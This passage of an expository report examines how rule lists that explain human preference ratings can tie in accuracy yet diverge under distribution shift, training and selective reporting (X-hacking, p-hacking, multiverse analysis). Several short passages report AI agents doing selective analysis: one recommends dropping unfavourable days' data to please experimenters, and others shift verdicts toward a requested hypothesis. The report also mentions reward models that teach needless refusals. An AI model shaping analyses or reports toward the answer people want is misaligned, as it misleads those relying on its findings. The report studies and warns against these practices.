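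They scored both reward models on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark on which guessing gets 25%. The model trained on the original ratings scored 8.9%, far worse than guessing, and the model trained after 1,000 reversals scored 46.2%. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 37%, meaning 37 percentage points. Scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

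Reversing ratings also changed the ranking of language models. Arena uses Elo scores, in which a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the time. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Because only the labels changed, the experiment is good evidence that those ratings made the reward model less safe. It is much weaker evidence about the raters' reasons, because a model can learn a feature that didn't influence any rater's choice.

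The researchers chose which ratings to reverse by the feature's numerical value, so the wording of the explanation did not directly affect the choice. The feature could be described as "refuses the user's request", "declines to produce toxic content" or "lectures the user", and the researchers would have reversed the same 1,000 ratings in each case. The description mattered earlier, when it led them to notice a problem and inspect the pairs.

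An annotator who selected the pairs using a rival description might have got worse results. "Refuses the user's request" applies to far more than 1,000 pairs, and some of those refusals may be of harmless requests. Reversing all of those ratings could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals. "Lectures the user" would select yet another set, including preachy answers to ordinary questions. The experiment did not test these alternatives or 1,000 pairs chosen by a simple filter for toxic content, which might have worked just as well.

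Two descriptions can also select the same pairs but call for different remedies. Reversing the ratings is reasonable if raters wanted the unsafe content, but it would reward a condescending tone if that tone was mainly what they disliked about the refusals. In that case, it would be better to rewrite the refusals politely and collect new ratings, which would also show which description was right.

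### When the mix of responses changes

So far, the lists have been applied to responses like those that people rated. Lists that predict equally well on these can predict different ratings for other kinds of responses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Some of these models may do well on data from other sources and others badly, but the developer can't tell which from the held-out data.

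One experiment compared 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All were about 75.9% accurate on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The classifiers that did best on the ordinary photographs were not reliably better on the pixelated ones, so choosing a classifier by its ordinary test score would not have helped.

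The classifiers also disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures. Two of them gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of this increase comes from the choice of classes, because ObjectNet covers only some of those in the ordinary test, and the two classifiers already disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary photographs of those classes. They were also much less accurate on ObjectNet, and classifiers that make more errors can disagree more often.

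Li proves a result that shows how large the gap between two explanations can become. Suppose that an explanation's average loss on the original data is within ε₀ of the true model's, but that in one region its loss is higher by an average of δ. Now let a share λ of new data come from that region while the rest follows the original mix. The explanation's excess loss on the new data is

(1 − λ) × (original gap) + λδ

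The original gap cannot be lower than −ε₀, so the excess is at least λδ − ε₀. If δ = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.01 and half the new data come from the region, it is at least

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.09

For predictions that are either right or wrong, an explanation whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the true model's is now at least nine points behind.

A region can have this effect even if it is too small to notice. Suppose raters respond to detail, and the length rule does 20 points worse than the detail rule on pairs in which one response is padded. If those pairs make up 5% of the original data and the rules do equally well on the rest, the length rule does only one point worse overall. If half the new data consist of such pairs and the other half follows the original mix, it does 10.5 points worse. The inequality applies to any two tied lists, whether or not either is true, because the proof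 uses only their losses.

Li presents the theorem as a reason to combine explanations, as RashomonLLM does, but the inequality applies equally to a combined explanation that does badly in some region. The theorem does not show that such a region exists for a particular list or that new data will come from it. In the example, the guarantee is informative only when more than 5% of the new data comes from the region, since λδ must exceed ε₀.

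The theorem also assumes that people judge the responses in a region as they did before, but with ratings, the people may change too. Movva and colleagues found that an informal tone strongly raises a response's win rate on Arena, while on PRISM a dislike of informality was the largest effect of any feature they compared. A list that fits Arena may therefore fail on PRISM even for similar responses.

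### Guiding training

Training a model on a rule can produce more of the cases where the rule predicts ratings poorly. If a developer uses Constitutional AI with a list of principles that rewards length, the model may learn to give more padded answers, for which length is a poor guide to what raters like.

The choice of explanation matters little under mild selection. Suppose that length and detail are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8, and that a developer keeps the longest of 16 responses to each prompt. The chosen response will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in length and 1.41 in detail. Choosing the most detailed response instead would give 1.41 in length and 1.77 in detail, so either rule produces much of the increase that the other would. The results diverge once the model learns to add length without detail, because the correlation between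 the two then weakens.

The best evidence that such divergence happens comes from reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had similar accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data. A language model trained with one of them became closely tuned to that reward model's preferences, and the reward models tended to disagree more as training went on. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a reason an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal this. Benchmarks use a fixed collection of responses, while during training a reward model scores only what the current language model writes. A literature review in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee good results from training.

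These findings should partly apply to rule lists, since a judge applying a list also assigns preferences to responses nobody has rated. The danger may be smaller, because a developer can read a list and notice that it rewards length. A judge may also not reward obvious padding, even when the list seems to call for it. In *Beyond Preferences*, the closest direct comparison, models trained on different lists scored similarly on benchmarks but differed in emphasis.

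### Where the choice made little difference

Several results suggest that any good list of rules will do. When Clifford and colleagues rewrote rules to be broader and more precise, the judge's average accuracy rose by only one point. The three extraction procedures that Henneking and Beger compared on harmlessness ratings scored within 0.2 points of one another. In both cases, the rules differed much more noticeably than the accuracy of the predictions.

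But these studies measured accuracy on held-out ratings from the same source, and tied lists are by definition equally accurate on those. The studies support choosing arbitrarily among tied lists when the aim is to predict more ratings of that kind. They are poor evidence about audits, where one missing rule can matter, or about training, where the responses change. The judge may also have hidden real differences between the lists, since a majority vote gained about four points from the same rewriting.

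A developer with several tied lists can check whether the choice matters by trying the planned action with each, at least on a small scale. For relabelling, this means comparing which ratings each list would reverse. For training, it means applying the lists to responses from the partly trained model and repeating the comparison as training proceeds. At the prices Clifford and colleagues report, having a judge apply two lists to 1,000 pairs costs less than $2. If the lists lead to nearly the same changes, the developer can use any of them. Clifford and colleagues suggest treating cases where the lists conflict as places where the rules are too vague or fail to settle a trade-off. They suggest having people inspect those cases or revise the rules before training begins.

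## How selective reporting misleads, and how to limit it

A developer with several tied lists can compare what each would lead to, but readers of a published report usually see only one list, which can mislead them even if every sentence in the report is true. For example, an analyst may correctly report that "prefer the more detailed response" predicts 65% of the ratings but omit that "prefer the longer response" does too.

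### True explanations that mislead

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give a fictional example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob tells her that the model would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, but he leaves out that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man, so Alice has no reason to suspect discrimination.

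Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if one that was better by the provider's own criterion was available. Bob had said that he preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, so by that standard he should have given the one about gender. Under this definition, choosing one of two equally accurate rule lists is not cherry-picking, because neither is better when judged by accuracy. The analyst may have good reasons for the choice, such as a list's usefulness to a developer. But readers who do not know about the tie are likely to assume that the published list fit the ratings better than the alternatives.

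A provider can also choose the criterion after seeing the explanations. In another of Hinns and colleagues' examples, the explanation that changes the fewest facts involves gender, but a different standard measure of closeness ranks an explanation without gender first. The same is possible with rule lists. On PRISM, GPT-5.4-mini's list was the most accurate with a judge as the executor and GPT-4o's was the most accurate with a majority vote, so an analyst could present either list as the best by reporting only one executor. Researchers call this practice fairwashing when the aim is to make a model look fairer than it is.

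### Deliberate and unnoticed selection

A similar problem in science is p-hacking, in which a researcher tries several analyses of the same data and reports only those with a statistically significant result. Decisions about which cases to exclude or which variables to control for, called researcher degrees of freedom, each give the researcher another chance of finding a significant result. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level will still produce at least one significant result 64% of the time.

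Researchers can select results without intending to deceive. In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that a p-value can be invalid even if the researcher ran only one test, because the researcher might have chosen a different test if the data had been different.

An analyst can report selectively by stopping at the first list of rules that looks sensible. An analyst who gets odd rules about recipes, for example, suspects a fault, changes the prompt and tries again, but stops once a run produces rules about clarity and accuracy. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they give unexpected lists more scrutiny than expected ones.

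Even a mild tendency of this kind has a noticeable effect. Suppose that 60% of runs produce a list with a rule about length. An analyst who considers length superficial reruns the procedure half of the time when such a rule appears, and otherwise accepts the list. The accepted list then omits length in

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57%

of cases, instead of the 40% that a single run would give. On average, this takes only 1.4 runs, so the analyst may not remember having selected anything.

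*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) argues that AI agents that carry out analyses make selective analysis much easier to do and much harder to detect. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff run experiments. Experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days.

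An agent's written conclusion can also change when its estimates barely do. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to try several defensible approaches and choose the result that best matched a hypothesis. The instruction barely changed either agent's estimates but reversed one agent's verdict on the hypothesis. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) concludes that whether agents select results in this way depends on the model and the context.

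Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers need more explanation methods for questioning models, rather than for justifying their decisions. An analyst looking for faults has less reason to stop at a reassuring explanation, but may stop too early at an alarming one.

### X-hacking

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) extends p-hacking to explanations of predictive models. X-hacking means searching among equally accurate models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. Sharma and colleagues call this "lying through omission", because each decision in the chosen analysis would be defensible by itself.

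They tested how easy this is on 23 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each dataset, they trained a baseline model with default settings and used SHAP scores to find the feature that mattered most to its predictions. They then ran software that built and compared many other models for an hour. Among the models that were more accurate than the baseline, they counted those in which that feature was no longer one of the three most important. The search found no such model for about a third of the datasets, but for a similar share, the feature was outside the top three in almost every more accurate model.

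The direction of an effect could change too. In a dataset on heart disease, several models that beat the baseline reversed the apparent effect of height. An analyst could use one of them to argue that being tall lowers the risk, without mentioning that height raised the predicted risk or had no effect in the baseline and other models.

Searching for the desired explanation from the start was faster than sorting through finished models. The search found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those.

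These results show that an analyst can often change an explanation without losing accuracy, but they don't measure how often different explanations predict equally well. The baseline used default settings, so other models could be considerably better. If nearly every better model ranks different features first, the baseline's explanation may be poor, and replacing it would not be deceptive. The SHAP scores also came from samples of 100 cases, so some changes in rank may be noise. Datasets where the search failed may still be open to X-hacking, because the search ran for only an hour and excluded models slightly less accurate than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in published work.

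### Why redundant features make it easier

Sharma and colleagues used simulated data to study what makes a feature vulnerable to X-hacking. When two features carried much of the same information, importance could shift from one to the other without reducing the model's accuracy. They could reverse the apparent effect of a redundant feature, but not of one with unique information. They conclude that X-hacking is impossible if all features are independent.

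That conclusion is too strong for short rule lists scored by accuracy. Suppose that length and detail are unrelated, so the two rules pick the same response in half of all pairs. Raters choose that response 80% of the time and split evenly on the other pairs. Each rule is then right on

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

of pairs. Using both rules and tossing a coin when they conflict also gives 65%. An analyst could report length, detail or both with the same accuracy, even though the attributes are independent and both predict the ratings.

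A measure that accounts for confidence, such as the AUC, would expose this omission. A model that uses both rules can be more confident when they agree, which raises the AUC from 0.65 to 0.73. In the original example, where length and detail usually occur together, using both raises it only from 0.65 to 0.67. Redundancy therefore remains the harder problem, but analysts should report the AUC as well as accuracy.

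More data can also leave less room for selective reporting. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared the explanations of well-performing models on five tabular datasets. The explanations varied widely when the models were trained on fewer than 128 cases, and converged as the sample grew. Rating datasets are usually larger than this, though some explanations will remain equally predictive no matter how many ratings are collected.

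The software matters too. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two programs that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. They defined

hackability = 1 − (largest share of good models that rank the same feature in their top k)

With a small tolerance, this was close to zero on most datasets for AutoGluon but much higher for H2O. Part of the gap may be because the researchers measured importance differently for H2O's neural networks.

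A hackability score of zero also doesn't rule out selective reporting. Woźnica and colleagues take it to mean that no manipulation is possible without losing accuracy, but it requires only that the good models agree on one feature. For example, every good rule list might reward factual accuracy, while half also reward length and the other half also reward detail. Hackability would be zero, but the analyst could still choose whether to tell readers about length or detail.

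### The choices behind a rule list

The evidence on X-hacking comes from tabular data and feature-importance scores. No published study appears to have tested it directly on written rules. But the conditions for it are present, because lists of rules from different models can predict ratings equally well while sharing little content, and an analyst makes many choices in producing a list.

| Choice | Defensible options | What it can change |
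|---|---|---|
| Model | Any capable language model as discoverer or annotator | Which rules it proposes and how it applies them |
| Prompt | Ask for specific rules or general ones | Whether rules about particular topics appear |
| Seed | Any number | Which rule survives the random draw from each cluster |
| Number of clusters | 100 for 400 candidate rules, or more or fewer | How many rival rules the procedure drops before testing |
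| Coverage threshold | 2%, 4% or 10% of pairs | Whether rules about rare cases survive |
| Selection metric | Score rules separately or as a group | Whether the list repeats one idea or covers several |
| Executor | Judge, majority vote, priority vote or trees | Which list scores best and which rules seem to dominate |

Changing the coverage threshold alone can greatly change a list of rules. Inverse Constitutional AI's default of 10% would have removed at least half the rules from each of the two tied PRISM lists that Clifford and colleagues published. An analyst could defend the default because it helps exclude trivial rules, or a lower threshold because it helps catch rare but serious problems.

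Six models, two prompts, five seeds, three numbers of clusters, three thresholds, two selection metrics and five executors give 5,400 combinations. Only the first three choices require the discoverer to write new rules, so 60 runs would produce all the candidates.

The closest test with text concerns annotation. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, using at least five prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. In 68.3% of cases where there was a true effect, at least one combination reversed its direction.

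The 94.4% is partly due to the number of attempts. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, 90 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the figure to 69.7%. The more relevant figure for an honest analyst is about 31%, which is how often a single reasonable combination led to a wrong conclusion with the best models. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

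Errors were most common when results were close to the significance threshold. Rule lists have a similar threshold because they include only the top five or 30 rules by score. The rules near that cutoff are probably the easiest to add or remove by changing the annotator.

### How repeated runs create a choice

An analyst does not need thousands of combinations to find a list without an unwelcome rule. If a rule appears in a share p of independent runs, the chance that at least one of n runs omits it is

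1 − pⁿ

If a rule appears in 60% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs omits it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Five runs would cost $11 at the price per run that Findeis and colleagues report.

| Share of runs that include the rule | Omitted at least once in 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
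| 99% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

An analyst who wanted to report a bias towards length could do so just as easily, because five runs have a 99% chance of including the 60% rule at least once. In 91% of cases, the five runs include both lists with the rule and lists without it.

Recurrence rates can vary widely. In *Language-Guided Hypotheses Generation for Sparse SMEFT Analyses* (2026), a study in particle physics, a language model proposed the same hypothesis in 45 of 50 runs. The three most frequent hypotheses made up 93% of its proposals, and each of the rest appeared in at most five runs. If rule lists follow a similar pattern, their less common rules would be easy to leave out.

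The calculation treats the runs as independent repetitions of one procedure. Using a different discoverer for each run makes an omission more likely. If five discoverers, each run once, have a 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30% chance of including the rule, the average is still 60%, but the chance that at least one list omits it rises to 95%.

### What an outsider can detect

Sharma and colleagues suggest two ways to look for X-hacking. A reviewer who has the raw data can build many plausible models, plot the importance each gives to a feature, and see where the published value falls. A value far from the rest is consistent with selection. The reviewer can also compare the steps in the analyst's code with those in the paper and with usual practice in the field. This may reveal an unusual step, but it can miss X-hacking because an X-hacker picks steps that look ordinary.

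For rule lists, the first method would mean rerunning the procedure and counting how often each rule appears. This works worst when the lists vary a lot between reruns, which is also when an analyst can most easily find one that omits an unwanted rule. If a list omits a rule that appears in 60% of reruns, the reviewer has learned little, because an honest analyst who ran the procedure once would omit it 40% of the time. An omission is suspicious at the 5% level only if the rule appears in at least 95% of reruns, and an analyst who tried five runs would have at most a 23% chance of getting a list without such a rule. Several reports from one source provide better evidence. If ten independent analyses all omit the 60% rule, the chance of that happening without selection is about one in 10,000.

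Hinns and colleagues found similar limits in experiments on census data. They generated explanations with and without permission to mention sensitive features such as sex and marital status. In 25 of 100 comparisons between the two settings, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average. An auditor who expected selected explanations to be of lower quality would have missed those cases. In a separate test, an auditor who examined ten cases would have found no sign of selection, while one who examined 100 would have found eight.

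### Preregistration and held-out ratings

An analyst who preregisters an analysis publishes a dated plan before seeing the results. For a rule list, the plan should specify every choice in the table above, the number of runs and how the analyst will choose or combine the lists. Readers can then tell if the analyst changed the prompt after getting an unwelcome list. Sharma and colleagues caution that a plan must cover all the models and settings that automated software could try. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing a set of seeds in advance.

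A preregistered plan cannot prove that the analyst had not already tried the procedure. This is especially a problem for public datasets such as PRISM, for which researchers have already published rule lists. An analyst who has read that DeepSeek's list emphasises empathy and GPT-4o-mini's emphasises practical advice can preregister whichever model suits the intended conclusion. Collecting new ratings after publishing the plan reduces this risk.

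Preregistration also doesn't remove the tie between explanations. If a rule appears in 60% of runs, an honest analyst who plans one run and reports it will still omit that rule 40% of the time. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend preregistering several configurations and reporting all the results.

A final set of held-out ratings, used only once and after the analyst has chosen a list, gives a fair estimate of that list's accuracy. Suppose ten lists are all truly 65% accurate and the analyst picks one because it omits length. Since accuracy played no part in the choice, the list will also score about 65% on the final set. Readers can then confirm the published accuracy, but they learn nothing about the other nine lists.

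### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Researchers can also run all the defensible analyses and report every result. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx and colleagues called this multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). In *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed a related method that sorts the results by size and shows which choices produced each one. It also tests whether the results as a whole are stronger than expected by chance.

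A multiverse analysis can show how much a published finding depends on its authors' choices. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) identified nine decisions in a published study and combined the plausible options into 3,072 analyses. Only six reproduced the original findings.

For rule lists, an analyst could report how many of the 5,400 combinations produce a list with a rule about length, and how accurate the lists are with and without that rule. Breaking the count down by choice would be more informative than the total. If length appears in 90% of lists from one discoverer and 30% from another, the choice of discoverer strongly affects whether it appears. Generating and testing all the lists would cost roughly $2,000 at the average prices that Clifford and colleagues report.

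The analyst could adapt the test for chance results by randomly reversing which response each rater preferred and repeating the procedure. If the length rule appears in 60% of lists from the real ratings and almost as many from the scrambled ones, its recurrence is poor evidence about the raters, because the discoverer tends to propose the rule even when the ratings are scrambled.

Someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that there is no "correct" multiverse, and that including too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects. An analyst could lower the share of lists that mention length by adding several similar discoverers whose lists rarely include it. Bounds on a rule's importance are less vulnerable to this because they do not depend on how many lists support each conclusion.

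A multiverse can also leave out the choices that matter most. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) discusses an experiment by Breznau and colleagues (2022) in which many research teams analysed the same data. The differences the organisers could identify between the teams' analyses explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

With language models, some of the variation comes from chance. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three AI agents analysed the same financial data repeatedly, and two runs of the same agent reached different conclusions between 12% and 20% of the time. An analyst should therefore run each combination of settings several times. Otherwise, they may mistake chance differences between runs for effects of the settings.

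### Disclosing the procedure

Clifford and colleagues recommend that analysts name the discoverer, annotator and executor. Doing so lets readers see that another model might have produced different rules, and lets other researchers repeat the procedure. Analysts should also report the prompts, seeds and thresholds, and the number of runs, including discarded ones.

Disclosure does not prove that the published run was the only one. Hinns and colleagues point out that repeating a procedure can confirm that it produces the published explanation, but not that the explanation is typical of all the runs. If an AI agent did the analysis, publishing its full log would make discarded runs easier to find, unless the analyst ran them in a separate session.

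A named annotator may still have misapplied the rules. Baumann and colleagues found that conclusions based on just 100 human labels had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for conclusions based on an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. If a conclusion depends on one rule, the analyst should have people apply that rule to a random sample of pairs.

### Two reports on the same ratings

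The 100 ratings in the length-and-detail example can support two very different reports. This one is misleading:

> A language model proposed rules for predicting which response people prefer. On 100 held-out pairs, the rule "prefer the more detailed response" predicted 65% of ratings, significantly more than guessing would (p < 0.01). Adding a rule about length did not improve accuracy.

Each sentence in the report is true, but a reader will probably conclude that raters value detail and do not care about length. The report would still be true if the analyst swapped "more detailed" and "longer" throughout, because each rule predicts 65% of the ratings and neither improves on the other. The report also omits how many lists the analyst produced.

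For a sound report, suppose that the analyst planned five runs, of which three produced the length rule and four produced the detail rule:

> The rules "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the more detailed response" each predicted 65% of 100 held-out ratings (95% confidence interval: 55% to 74%). They picked the same response in 90 pairs, and raters chose that response in 60 of them. In the other ten pairs, raters chose the longer response five times and the more detailed one five times. These ratings do not show whether length, detail or both influenced the raters. A related attribute, such as completeness, might explain the choices equally well. The length rule appeared in three of the five planned runs and the detail rule in four. The appendix includes all five lists and the plan published before the first run, identifies the discoverer, annotator and executor, and gives the prompts,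 seeds and thresholds.

A developer who reads the second report knows not to reward detail based on these ratings, and can see that the next step is to collect more pairs in which the longer response is less detailed. The developer still has to trust the analyst's claim that there were only five runs.
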